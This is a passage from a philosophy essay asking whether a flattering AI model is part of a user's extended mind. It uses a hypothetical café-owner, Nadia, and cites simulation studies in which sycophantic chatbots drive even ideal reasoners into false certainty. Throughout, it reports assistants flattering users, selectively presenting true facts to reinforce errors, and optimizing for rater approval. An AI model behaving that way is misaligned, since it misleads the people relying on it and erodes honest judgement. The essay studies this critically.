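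They also cite a result that complicates Osler's emphasis on companionship. In a general knowledge task, people's beliefs shifted more when they thought a chatbot was intelligent, and believing it was conscious was a weaker predictor of the shifts. Nadia might be persuaded just as easily by an assistant she regarded as a clever machine rather than a companion.

Newspapers often call the severe cases "AI psychosis". Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object to the term, though Osler used it in the subtitle of her earlier paper. People apply it to those whose existing illness gets worse, those who seem to become ill through using a chatbot, and those who fall in love with one, and these groups may need quite different help or none. A delusion that involves AI also need not be a new kind of illness. In 1810, James Tilly Matthews believed that a machine called an "air loom"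 was influencing him. Nielsen and Osler add that if chatbots could easily cause psychosis by themselves, there should be many more cases, given how many people use them.

They also think *folie à deux* is at best a metaphor here. In the classic description, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to a companion, and a chatbot isn't psychotic. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) use the term "AI-associated delusions" instead. They propose that three features of chatbots may combine to produce these delusions: copying the user's language, tailoring content to the user, and agreeing without checking. Nobody has yet properly tested this hypothesis either.

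Nielsen and Osler still see a use for the alarming name, since public pressure may push companies to take more care. The name is less useful for thinking about Nadia, who is excited and misinformed, but nothing about her suggests illness. If her assistant distorts her thinking, it must do so as ordinary biases do, and the worst cases in the news are poor evidence of that.

### A bias that somebody else trains

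A company trained Nadia's assistant to produce answers that raters like, whereas nobody develops her optimism, adjusts it every few months, or measures how people react to it. One might therefore say that only the optimism belongs to Nadia and that the assistant's agreement belongs to the company's product.

But the origin of a bias doesn't determine whose it is, since other people also shape the biases in our heads. Nadia may be an optimist because her parents praised everything she made at school, but her optimism is still her own. Clark and Chalmers allowed that even tampering with someone's memory can perhaps give them a new belief.

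The company's continuing control over the tool is a more serious difference. Osler borrows a case from the philosopher Robert Clowes, whose Cloud-Otto keeps his favourite places in New York in an app instead of a notebook. The company upgrades its service, and the free version now shows him the ten most popular places in the city. He keeps visiting them, without knowing that the list is no longer his own. A strict defender of parity has to say that the company changed Otto's mind overnight, which sounds strange but describes rather well what the company did to him. But if the company can do it again next month, Otto has much less control over this part of his mind than over his brain, because nobody else has that kind of access to his brain.

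The assistant's agreement also gets around some of the limits on wishful thinking. According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), people usually reach and keep a conclusion they want only if they can justify it to themselves, which keeps them from believing just anything. This idea comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's work and is usually called the "illusion of objectivity". Without an assistant, Nadia would have had to find her own reasons on the bus home for thinking that four months' savings were enough, and she might have failed. An assistant can write her three good paragraphs of reasons within minutes.

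So the assistant supplies the part that is difficult to achieve through motivated reasoning alone, rather than simply doing outside her head what motivated reasoning does inside it. This is awkward for an argument that relies on the two playing the same role, but a defender can give up strict parity and argue, as Heersmink does, that an outside resource may complement the brain. Osler mentions Evelyn Tribble's account of how actors at the Globe Theatre kept an enormous number of parts in mind by using props, plot diagrams and the layout of the stage, which supported their memory without resembling it.

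*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* interprets Osler's account this way, and lists endless patience and instant, flattering storytelling among the things a chatbot adds to a brain. Just as a stage helps actors with their lines, a chatbot could help Nadia deceive herself. But anyone who gives this reply can no longer say that the assistant is just another bias like those she already has, because she and the assistant together may make mistakes that she couldn't make alone.

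### Agreement that feels like a second opinion

If Nadia's sister and her accountant both liked the plan, their approval would be better evidence for it than her own. When the assistant calls the plan "excellent," she responds much as if someone else had looked at it and approved. In the formal model in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), even a user who isn't prone to wishful thinking becomes overconfident by treating the chatbot's agreement as independent evidence.

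This is a problem for the distorting-extension view. If Nadia saw the answer as her own optimism repeated back to her, it would give her no extra confidence. It persuades her because she doesn't see it as part of herself. The first step in Gertler's reconstruction therefore looks doubtful, because the answer explains her decision the way a friend's advice would, not the way a bias would.

A defender can reply that a person's own bias also works only while she misunderstands where a belief came from. If Nadia had noticed on the bus that she believed in the café because she wanted to, she would have been less confident. The illusion of objectivity keeps people from noticing this. The parallel isn't perfect, since a conclusion can seem objective to her without seeming to come from someone else.

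Hearing voices is a closer case. Durbin and colleagues report that Chail heard voices that started to fade when he took medication. People who hear voices often experience them as someone else speaking, though the voices are products of their own minds. So the assistant could feel like another person to Nadia and still be part of her mind. But the example gives no reason to think that it is. We count the voices as part of Chail's mind because his brain produced them, and Nadia's brain didn't produce the word "excellent". The case for counting the assistant as part of her mind rests on how she uses it, and she uses it much as she would use an adviser.

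Osler's account suggests a better reply, that people can share their thinking with others who also act as a check on it. A married couple reminiscing about a holiday confirm each other's memories, and if both have the same false memory, each may become surer of it. One partner may also deliberately mislead the other. The second opinion is still part of the remembering, so the assistant's agreement could be part of Nadia's thinking in the same way.

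This reply works, but it supports a weaker claim. Even if the false memory of the holiday belongs to the couple, it doesn't follow that the husband is part of his wife's mind. Osler describes thinking as more or less distributed and takes no position on whether the extended mind is simply the far end of that scale. So one can accept that Nadia's mistake about the café spans her and the assistant, but deny that the assistant is part of her mind in the way Otto's notebook is part of his.

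It is also doubtful whether the assistant can play the husband's part. Nielsen and Osler argue that a chatbot has no perspective of its own and no stake in how things are, so it can't offer the resistance that another person's view of the same world provides. They worry that heavy users may slowly lose their grip on what other people count as real while still feeling that they have company, which they call "existential drift". (They too describe this as speculative.)

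Oddly, their argument helps the distorting-extension view. If the conversation contains only one real perspective, it is more like brooding with an unusually fluent aid than like a marriage, and the thoughts that come back to Nadia are largely her own, though training has tilted them. Dohnány and colleagues point out that raters have biases too, including a preference for whatever supports their existing beliefs, and that training passes these on to the chatbot. Nadia therefore gets her own opinion back, slightly altered by the biases of thousands of raters.

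### Whose belief it is

Suppose that Nadia does come to believe that her plan is excellent. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, offer a way to ask how far the belief is hers. They define belief offloading as using an outside resource to form, keep up or revise a belief, whether or not one means to, and they give three conditions for it:

- **Dependence.** The person holds the belief partly because of what the AI said or how it framed the matter.
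- **Commitment.** The person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- **Sustained conformity.** The belief goes on guiding the person later and in other situations, in line with what the AI first said.

Offloading comes in degrees. A case that meets only the conditions of dependence and commitment may already count, and sustained conformity marks when the belief has settled in. In one of their examples, a user asks for help wording a complaint to a partner. The AI drafts the message and remarks that the partner has been inconsiderate. If the user then starts an argument and for months afterwards treats the partner as someone who doesn't respect them, the user has offloaded a belief about the partner, despite asking only for help with a message.

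Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with delegation, in which a person has the AI do research but makes the decision themselves. Nadia asked for a verdict on opening a café and adopted it, when she could have asked for the arguments for and against and made up her own mind.

Dependence is the hardest condition to apply to Nadia. Guingrich and colleagues say that the AI must present the belief in a way the person would not have arrived at alone, and Nadia wanted the café before she used the assistant. But they also count a belief as dependent if the person keeps it because the AI keeps affirming it. It helps to separate what she believes from how firmly she believes it. If she would have given the plan no better than an even chance of working when she was on the bus, and is now 90% sure it will work, then most of her confidence depends on the assistant, even though the idea was hers.

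She meets the commitment condition when she hands in her notice on Monday. She would meet the remaining condition if, a year later, she signed a lease on a second shop because she still believed she had an eye for premises. By then, one agreeable answer would have led her to further beliefs that she never raised with the assistant.

She may not notice any of this. Guingrich and colleagues point out that dependence is about what caused a belief, so a person can depend on an AI and still feel that they decided alone. An assistant that confirms the user's views makes it especially easy to feel this way, because it returns a conclusion the user already held.

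Guingrich and colleagues place their account in the extended mind tradition, but it doesn't fit well with the extended mind thesis. Offloading a belief means moving some of it to another system. If the assistant is part of Nadia's mind, nothing has moved out, just as Inga doesn't offload her belief about the museum onto her memory. Someone who thinks the assistant is a distorting extension of Nadia's mind should say that the belief is simply hers. The worry that she has lost ownership of it fits better if the assistant is outside her mind or only loosely attached to it. Guingrich and colleagues leave open the minimum condition for owning a belief.

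A faulty belief is still the believer's own. *Revisiting delusions to demystify human agency* (2024) argues that we call a belief delusional partly because it seems central to the speaker's identity, even though we find it implausible. Chail falsely believed that he was an assassin, and that belief was about as much his own as a belief can be.

Whether Nadia is answerable for her belief depends partly on what it means to believe something. Guingrich and colleagues hold that it means taking a position that others can ask one to give reasons for. If a friend asks Nadia on Sunday why she likes the plan, she can talk about the street and the coffee, but if the friend asks why she thinks her savings will last, she can only say that the assistant called the plan excellent. She has her own reasons for thinking a café is appealing and almost none for thinking she can afford one, so the first belief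 is more fully hers than the second. A simple way to test which beliefs are her own would be to ask her to defend the plan without mentioning the assistant.

Someone else can be to blame for a belief that is a person's own. If a rival secretly changes an address in Otto's notebook, Otto acts on his own belief when he walks to the wrong street, but the rival is at fault. Likewise, the developer of Nadia's assistant bears much of the blame for its praise of weak plans, even if the resulting belief is entirely hers. Nadia isn't quite in Otto's position, because she could have asked about the rent and she knew that she talks herself into things. But she had asked the assistant to challenge her for that reason, and she couldn't have known how little effect her request would have.

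Chail's sentence depended on a similar question. He received a hybrid order, under which he stays in a secure hospital until he is well enough to go to prison. The judge thought he deserved prison because his homicidal thoughts had come before his psychosis. That reasoning, as Durbin and colleagues report it, concerned his illness, but the thoughts were also still his own despite Sarai's encouragement.

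Over a longer period, ownership gets harder to judge, because an assistant can influence the standards a person judges it by. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* draws on Heersmink's idea that people build their identity as a life story, with the help of things like diaries and photographs, and that a flawed aid can make that identity unstable. Guingrich and colleagues fear a gradual drift into values that a person neither chose nor examined. Suppose the assistant spends another five years telling Nadia that she is bold and has good instincts. She may come to see herself that way, and when it praises her next plan, the praise will sound like something she has always known. That belief would feel more fully her own than the one about the café, and she would have even less idea where it came from.

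## The case that it is no part of the mind

Fred Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert reject the extended mind thesis even for Otto's notebook. One of their main objections is that a thing can be closely connected to a process without being part of it. A kettle depends on a power station whenever it boils, but it isn't part of the power station. If the notebook isn't part of Otto's mind for this reason, then Nadia's assistant isn't part of her mind either.

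Other opponents accept the notebook as part of the mind and exclude only the assistant. They can argue that the assistant is too much like another agent, that it hasn't earned its user's trust, that she never accepted its answers in advance, or that it only repeats her own view. Each argument relies on a different assumption, and some are much better than others, though people often conflate them.

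### Too much like another agent

Chalmers gave a lecture called "Does Generative AI Extend the Mind?" at a 2024 conference on social robots. Robophilosophy's *Keynote by David Chalmers*, a short conference report, quotes him as saying that "As social AI systems become increasingly agent-like, they will decreasingly extend the mind". Neither the report nor the abstract in Aarhus University's *Does Generative AI Extend the Mind?* gives his reasons. The abstract describes the lecture only as a discussion of whether and when such systems can extend the mind.

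One could argue that the parts of a mind serve that mind's ends, while something with ends of its own is a second party whose statements are testimony. On this view, an assistant becomes more like a colleague and less like a notebook as it does more planning and choosing for itself.

But Clark and Chalmers allowed in 1998 that a person's beliefs might be held partly by a spouse, a secretary or an accountant, all of whom are agents. They looked instead for a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. So being an agent doesn't by itself exclude the assistant. It seems to matter more whether the agent's own ends affect what it returns. A waiter who remembers that a customer likes the lamb may hold one of the customer's beliefs, but he isn't doing that when he recommends the fish because the kitchen has too much of it. Nadia's assistant isn't selling anything, though its training does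 tilt its answers towards what raters like.

It is also unclear how much of an agent the assistant is. In a later talk, summarized in the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes chatbots as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his warning that such states are "cheap" and need not be mental. Chalmers's example is a robot vacuum cleaner. By a standard this loose, parts of the brain might also count as quasi-agents. The system that keeps you upright behaves as if it wanted you not to fall, but it is still part of you.

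Chalmers also thinks the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than the model or the hardware. If so, the memory that makes Nadia's assistant a distinct quasi-agent is also one of the best reasons for counting it as part of her mind.

In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou point out that an AI assistant, unlike a human one, has no position or circumstances of its own and exists only in relation to its user's. They suggest that users should be able to recognize what the assistant does on their behalf as something they would or could have done themselves. This test is reasonable for an assistant that books tables, but it is a poor safeguard against flattery, because on the night of the café Nadia herself would have called the plan excellent.

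Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo consider thinking with generative AI closer to thinking with other people than to using a notebook, but they still count the AI's contributions as part of the person's own creative process. So the resemblance to thinking with other people doesn't settle whether the AI is part of the user's mind.

Making assistants seem more human could even increase the trust that the extended mind thesis requires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that human-like features may encourage users to treat a system as a competent partner and defer to it, although nobody has established that these features cause lasting reliance. For now, an assistant's agency is a weak reason to deny that it is part of Nadia's mind if it only answers her questions. The reason would be stronger if the assistant pursued its own projects or worked partly for somebody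 else.

### Trust that nobody has earned

Otto accepts what he reads in his notebook without checking it. This may help make the notebook part of his mind simply because people treat their own memories the same way. Or it may help because his trust is warranted, since he wrote the entries with care and they have usually led him to the right place. On the second view, accepting a source without checking it helps make the source part of a person's mind only if that trust depends on reliability, so that the person would trust the source less if it became less reliable.

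Nadia's trust in a train timetable app depends on its reliability. If the app began to show the wrong times, she would miss trains and stop using it within a week. But if her assistant began to praise weak plans more often, she would enjoy its answers more. The bad results might take months to appear, and she could easily blame them on something else. Training an assistant on approval can therefore lead users to trust it without making it reliable.

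Some evidence suggests that people respond in this way. Neural Horizons' *The Validation Trap* reports two preregistered experiments (with plans fixed in advance) in which participants rated sycophantic answers more highly and trusted them more. People can also trust unreliable answers that don't flatter them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study of radiologists reading mammograms, whose accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. It also cites research in which language models mostly stated a confidence of 80–100% whether or not they were right, so Nadia can't judge how reliable an answer is by how sure it sounds.

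An earned-trust condition doesn't require every entry to be true. Twin Otto can still believe that the museum is on 51st Street, even though he wrote the address down wrong, because his notebook is otherwise good. The condition applies to the source as a whole, and to how his trust in it would change if its track record changed.

It is less clear that an assistant's reliability affects whether it is part of a user's mind. Clark uses the phrase "extended cognitive hygiene", which *Doom Researching* (2026) explains as the critical habits that keep delegated thinking from damaging the thinker. Those habits are good advice for Nadia, but her need for them doesn't show that the assistant is outside her mind. It could equally be a part of her mind that is in poor condition.

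Reliability is more obviously connected with knowledge than with belief. Even if Nadia's café plan happened to be good, she wouldn't know it, because the assistant would probably have praised a bad plan too. But she would believe it, and the extended mind thesis concerns beliefs whether or not they amount to knowledge. The earned-trust argument best identifies what is wrong with her reliance on the assistant, but it excludes the assistant from her mind only if badly founded trust can't make something part of a mind.

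### An answer she never accepted

The verdict on the café was new to Nadia, so unlike the entries in Otto's notebook, it fails the condition of past endorsement. In a footnote, Clark and Chalmers say that this condition, together with constant use, may make a belief depend partly on its history. They suggest either removing the history or keeping it as long as the belief depends mainly on present features.

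One reason to keep the requirement of past endorsement is that without it a person would have absurdly many beliefs, a problem philosophers call "cognitive bloat". If easy access and automatic acceptance were enough, Nadia would already believe everything the assistant would tell her if she asked, including its verdicts on plans she hasn't thought of yet. The requirement prevents this because only what she has already accepted can count as her belief.

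Clark and Chalmers also ask whether Otto would believe information that someone else had put into his notebook, but they decline to give a general answer. To Nadia, a new verdict from the assistant is rather like such an entry, because she trusts it but had no part in producing it.

The argument is convincing about what she believed before she read the answer. She had no belief that the plan was excellent, either in her head or in the assistant. She formed that belief after reading it, but people also form beliefs from newspapers, and the newspapers don't become part of their minds.

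But the extended mind thesis also covers processes, which often produce something new. Tetris players haven't already accepted a shape's new position when they press the button to rotate it. Likewise, someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in their head gets 408 without having believed it beforehand. If every result needed past endorsement, no reasoning could count as part of anyone's mind. The argument shows that the assistant wasn't storing Nadia's belief about the café, but not that it took no part in her thinking that evening.

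Past endorsement could still apply to the process that produced the answer, since people endorse a calculator without knowing its answers in advance. Nadia had asked the assistant to challenge her weak plans, so her endorsement would cover a new and unwelcome objection about the rent, but not praise for a plan that left out the rent. On this reading, she has a good reason to disown the praise. But disowning it may not remove it from her mind, since people also disown habits of thought that are plainly theirs.

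### Several copies of the morning paper

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its reports are true. The copies agree only because they came off the same press. If Nadia types that her plan is excellent and the assistant repeats her opinion, she has in effect bought a second copy, and she knows no more about the rent than before.

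*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists made the man's mistake. They treated an AI's predictions as independent of their own readings, although they also gave the predictions too little weight.

So Nadia shouldn't treat the answer as a second opinion, but that doesn't show that the assistant is outside her mind. Wittgenstein described someone trying to confirm one memory with another that can't itself be tested, and both memories belong to the same person. Parts of one mind often make poor checks on each other. If anything, the comparison favors the view that the assistant is part of Nadia's mind.

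To exclude the assistant, one would have to add that each part of a mind must contribute something the rest lacks. Otto's notebook returns his own view but passes this test, because his brain has lost the original. The assistant fails it, because Nadia's opinion of the café is still in her head. But the test is too strict, since a person who goes over the same worry for the tenth time adds nothing to it and is still thinking. The assistant's agreement also has an effect, because it makes Nadia surer of the plan. Redundancy is a good reason for her to discount the praise, but it is the weakest of the four arguments for excluding the assistant.

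### Maintainability

Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes a further condition for systems that include AI, which is that the person must keep checking whether a resource still meets Clark's three trust-and-glue conditions. If it stops meeting them, the person must expel it, and the combined system ends.

Oliveira's concern is control. Oliveira cites an experiment by David Ha in which a program could redesign a two-legged robot that had to get from one point to another. The program made the robot so tall that it could reach the end by falling over. This met the stated goal in a way nobody wanted, much as an assistant can earn high ratings by praising a weak plan. Oliveira also cites research suggesting that recommendation systems can change people's musical preferences without being designed to. Such changes are a serious problem for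 a person judging whether a resource still serves them, because the resource may have altered the standards they judge it by.

A reviewer asked Oliveira what would happen if the AI took over the evaluation. Oliveira answered that the AI must remain subordinate to the human, even in its internal design, and must have an off switch. The question is a practical one for an approval-optimized assistant, because Nadia's easiest way to check the assistant would be to ask it whether it has been honest with her, and its training may have made a reassuring reply likely.

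Her assistant almost certainly fails the condition. She can close the app, but she can't see when the company changes the model, and she can't compare its verdicts on good and weak plans. Its memory changes too. *The AI remembers you but the governance audit doesn't* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an assistant with persistent memory becomes a different system over time, because each session adds to the information it holds about the user. Oliveira's condition would exclude most commercial assistants on similar grounds. Oliveira accepts roughly this result and advises people not to form such systems with AI until they understand it better.

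The argument for the condition has a gap. Oliveira says that if people evaluated a resource only when they first adopted it, its later reliability would not matter. But a resource can need to stay reliable without anyone having to check it, just as a bridge must stay strong enough for its traffic whether or not an inspector visits.

Constant evaluation also conflicts with automatic trust. The conflict is milder if Nadia trusts individual answers but tests a sample of them every month. But Oliveira describes a decision at each moment the system has to act, which leaves little room for trust. And Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, may be unable to evaluate his notebook at all. The condition would then exclude Otto's notebook, the example it was meant to improve on. Maintainability is sensible advice about which assistants to rely on, but it is too strict as a condition for being part of a mind.

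### Could a brain pass?

Strict conditions create a more general problem. According to Oliveira, Clark treats the parity principle as a "veil of ignorance" that hides whether a component is inside the head, to avoid bias towards biology.

An optimist accepts her own favourable judgements without checking them and still trusts them when her plans fail. She never endorsed any of them in advance, and they mostly repeat what she hoped. Conditions strict enough to rule out Nadia's assistant as part of her mind should therefore also rule out the optimist's optimism, which is plainly part of hers.

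The tests that exclude the assistant would also exclude much of what we usually count as part of the mind. Memories that flatter us fail the test of earned trust, sudden hunches fail the test of past endorsement, and brooding fails the test of redundancy. Hardly anything in the brain is maintainable in Oliveira's sense, because people can't switch off their memories and can't evaluate them without using them. The argument from agency is less open to this objection, since few processes in the brain have anything like a separate set of aims.

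A defender of strict conditions has several replies, each with a price:

- The conditions could apply only to outside candidates, as Oliveira's do. The brain's processes would then belong by default, perhaps because they developed together. This keeps wishful thinking in the mind, but it gives up parity unless shared development can also admit an outside resource. Clark and Chalmers say that children's brains develop to complement the tools around them, so a tool used since childhood might qualify where Nadia's two-year-old assistant would not.
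- The conditions could concern something other than membership, such as knowledge, responsibility or good design. They would then be more plausible, but they would no longer exclude the assistant.
- One could follow Adams and Aizawa and exclude Otto's notebook as well. That needs no test of quality, but it does need some other way of telling parts from surroundings. Biempica (2026), in *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, notes that researchers have struggled to distinguish genuine components of cognition from background conditions that merely affect it.

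A better reply is to judge a whole faculty rather than its individual products. Human memory is reliable enough overall that we can count its flattering errors as faults in a part of the mind, and optimism isn't a separate part that we could exclude. But the same reasoning applies to the assistant. If most of what it tells Nadia is accurate, its flattery is a fault in a generally reliable part of her mind, as the distorting-extension view holds. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to treat the assistant's assessments of plans as separate from its other work.

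### Recall and assessment

Clark and Chalmers gave some support to such a division by saying that other people might meet their conditions only "in specific domains". An accountant might hold a client's beliefs about her tax bill but none of her beliefs about her marriage. The case for including devices is fairly easy to make for memory. In an interview on organism.earth's *What is Extended Mind?*, Chalmers says that a phone, or even the Internet, can in principle play the role of biological memory.

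The arguments against Nadia's assistant apply very differently to two of the questions she might ask it:

| Argument | "How much have I saved?" | "Is the café a good plan?" |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The assistant returns her own figure | Its training tilts the verdict |
| Earned trust | Her bank statement soon exposes an error | An error may take months to appear |
| Past endorsement | She entered the figure herself | Nobody had composed the verdict before |
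| Redundancy | It supplies a figure she may have forgotten | It returns an opinion she already holds |

So the assistant could be part of her mind when she uses it to remember her savings and an outside adviser when she asks it about the café. *Doom Researching* similarly distinguishes a researcher who uses AI to retrieve a reference but keeps the judgement for themselves from one who uses it to decide what to think.

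An engineer can partly separate the two tasks. Smart and colleagues built Digital Andy, a chatbot that draws on 58 of Clark's publications. When someone asks a question, the system converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored passages with the most similar numbers and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. The app also lists those passages. Smart and colleagues wanted to know whether the store had extended the model, rather than its user, and concluded that it had not. If Nadia's assistant displayed her own entries in this way, she could trust the entry about her savings as Otto trusts his notebook and still question the advice beside it.

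In practice the two tasks affect each other. The assistant had a record of Nadia's savings when it praised the café, but didn't mention them. If she asked what she had told it about running a business, it might mention her enthusiasm and leave out her doubts. Each remark would be accurate, but the selection would flatter her. Its memory may also contain conclusions about her that she never wrote, such as that she is bold. Only a record that she entered and can inspect has a clear claim to be treated like Otto's notebook.

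*AI as IA* (2025) offers an example on the other side. Theodore carries an AI adviser on moral questions everywhere and always accepts its advice without hesitation. Under the extended mind thesis, one might say that Theodore himself is reasoning about ethics when the adviser does, because the adviser has become part of his mind. If constant use, easy access and automatic acceptance are enough, it is hard to see why assessing plans should differ from recalling addresses.

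A promising difference between looking up a fact and asking for an assessment is how the person uses the resource. Nadia looks up her savings without thinking about who is answering, but when she asks about the café she wants an opinion other than her own, and she is encouraged because she seems to have received one. Theodore, as described, may no longer distinguish between these uses. The difference can't be that assessment is harder to do well, because the same mind can have an excellent memory for faces and a terrible sense of direction.

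*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* suggests a compromise that distinguishes two kinds of extension. A "constitutive" extension meets the trust-and-glue conditions, as the notebook does. In an "adaptive" extension, a person adjusts their trust to how well the system performs. On this view, Nadia's savings record could be a constitutive extension, and an assistant could be an adaptive one if she knew how well it had judged business plans in the past. The assistant that praised the café was neither, because she did not know how often it praised weak plans.

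### What divides the three positions

The positions differ partly over whether being part of a mind depends on the role something plays or on how well it plays that role. If role is enough, an assistant that Nadia uses as Otto uses his notebook is part of her mind, however badly it advises her. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, describe AI extenders in this spirit, as systems that can broaden what a person is able to do as a moral agent or undermine the person's autonomy. If quality also matters, an assistant that advises Nadia badly enough is not part of her mind. The comparison with wishful thinking supports the view that role is enough, though people can also disagree about which role an assistant plays.

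Whether agreement damages belief is a separate question, and experiments can help to answer it. A finding that confirming answers worsen people's judgement would be a serious problem for the good-extension view, while a finding that they don't would remove the main support for the distorting-extension view. But evidence of damage can't show whether the assistant is a distorting extension or an outside source, because a bad adviser misleads people just as a bias does. Such evidence would count against the assistant being part of the mind only for someone who already thought that being part of the mind depended on quality.

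The remaining question is whether users, on reflection, endorse the agreement. If Nadia understood how training had shaped the assistant and still wanted its encouragement, a defender of the good-extension view could treat some loss of accuracy as something she had chosen to accept. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that users are often uniquely placed to provide evidence about whether a system extends their thinking, supports it or makes them harmfully dependent. If Nadia rejected the praise after careful thought, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't serve her reflective interest. But it wouldn't show that the assistant was outside her mind, because people can reject their own biases and still have them.

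## What agreement does to users' beliefs and conduct

Suppose that Nadia's assistant agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong. She thinks the café is as likely to fail as to succeed, and the assistant tells her it will succeed. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, gives the effect this should have on her confidence:

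odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if she is right / chance of agreement if she is wrong)

Suppose a user is 50% confident in a belief, and her assistant agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong. If it agrees, she should multiply her even odds by 90/80, or 1.125, which raises her confidence to about 53%. If she wrongly thinks the assistant agrees only 30% of the time when she is wrong, she multiplies the odds by 3 and moves to 75%.

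Asking repeatedly makes the mistake much worse. Suppose she asks three times, gets three agreements and treats them as independent. With the true rates, she would be about 59% sure that her idea is good, but with the rates she imagines, she is 96% sure. At the true rates, the assistant would agree all three times with 73% of her good ideas and 51% of her bad ones. So if half her ideas are good, about four in ten of the ideas she feels 96% sure of are bad.

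Even 59% is probably too high, because the three answers may not be independent. If the assistant agrees because she sounds excited, and she sounds excited every time, the later answers give her no new evidence and she should stay at 53%.

An objection from an agreeable assistant should change her confidence much more than an agreement would. The assistant objects to 10% of her good ideas and 20% of her bad ones, so one objection halves the odds that an idea is good and should lower her confidence in it from 50% to 33%. That is enough to cancel almost six agreements.

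### A rational user who becomes deluded

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated what happens over a long conversation. Their user reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives. She starts undecided about whether vaccines are safe, and in the simulation they are. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
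2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts, which might be headlines from that day's news. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the truth and a 40% chance of favouring the false view.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial answer gives either of the two at random. A sycophantic answer gives whatever most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. The user revises her belief on the assumption that the answer was impartial.

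The chatbot only backs whatever the user said last and does not aim to convince her of anything in particular. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. At each step, they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted those in which the user became at least 99% sure of the false view at any point.

With these settings, each reported fact multiplies the user's odds by 60/40, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, she passes 99% confidence in the false view once she has heard twelve more facts for it than against it. This happens in fewer than one in a hundred conversations with an impartial chatbot. It happens in half of conversations with a chatbot that always flatters, because its reports don't depend on the truth and the user becomes certain of one view or the other. Even when only 10% of the answers were sycophantic,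 users became deluded significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot.

This process depends on what the user herself says. Once she is 88% sure of the false view, she voices it in 88% of rounds, and each time she may get more support for it. To separate the effect of this feedback from that of false claims alone, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of her opinion. It deluded some users too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did, however often the chatbots made up claims.

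The user is "ideal," as the paper's title puts it, in that she draws the right conclusions from her evidence, but she is wrong about how the chatbot selects it. Nadia makes the same mistake when she thinks her assistant agrees with only 30% of her bad ideas. It is not very surprising that someone who misunderstands her source ends up with false beliefs. The more interesting question is whether this still happens when the source can't lie, or when she knows it may flatter her.

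### Truthful chatbots and wary users

Chandra and colleagues tested both remedies. In the first, the chatbot could report only true facts but could choose which ones. Fewer users became deluded, but the number still rose with the share of sycophantic answers. Even when that share was only 10%, the number was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

The simulation's settings show how true facts can do this. A fact picked at random favours the false view 40% of the time, but when the chatbot has two facts to choose from, the chance that at least one favours the false view is 64%. If every answer is sycophantic, a user who is more than about 71% sure of the false view will on average move further from the truth, without hearing a false statement. Nadia's assistant could do the same by mentioning the busy pavement outside the shop and the success of another café two streets away,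 both of which might be true, and leaving out the rent.

The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She doesn't know how often it is, so she begins by treating every rate as equally likely and learns from the conversation. If the facts keep matching whatever she has just said, she trusts them less. The warning protected users considerably, but they still became deluded significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of the answers were sycophantic. Above that range the danger fell, because the flattery became obvious and the user stopped learning from it. Her confidence then stayed close to 50%, as it should for someone with no reliable source.

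Combining the remedies did not remove the problem either. Delusion still rose with sycophancy, and was significantly higher than with an impartial assistant once 20% of the answers were sycophantic. For a warned user, a sycophantic assistant that told only the truth was more dangerous than one that lied. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to recognize as flattery than made-up claims.

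Flattery can mislead even a perfect reasoner who knows about it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to an economic model of a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose that 40% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. With no evidence, she would convict nobody. The prosecutor designs a test that comes out positive for every guilty defendant and for two thirds of the innocent ones, and tells her exactly how it works. Eighty per cent of defendants test positive and half of these are guilty, so she convicts all of them. She convicts twice as many people as are guilty, even though she has made no error of reasoning.

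Chandra and colleagues regard their simulated ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist sycophancy. That holds only for people with no source of information besides the chatbot. Nadia can phone the letting agent, ask her sister or stop talking to the chatbot, none of which the simulated user can do. But knowing about flattery may help real people less than it helps the simulated user. In two cases from press reports that the paper cites, users came to suspect sycophancy and continued to spiral.

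In the simulation, a general warning about flattery helps users but isn't enough for them to correct for it. This is a problem for one defence of the confirming assistant as a good extension of the mind, that users who know about the flattery can allow for it. Users would be in a much better position if they knew the actual rates, 90% and 80%, or could get a frank assessment from somewhere else.

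The simulation can't show whether the chatbot is part of the user's mind, because a memory that recalled only facts that suited her current opinion would produce the same numbers.

### The rule behind 2-4-6

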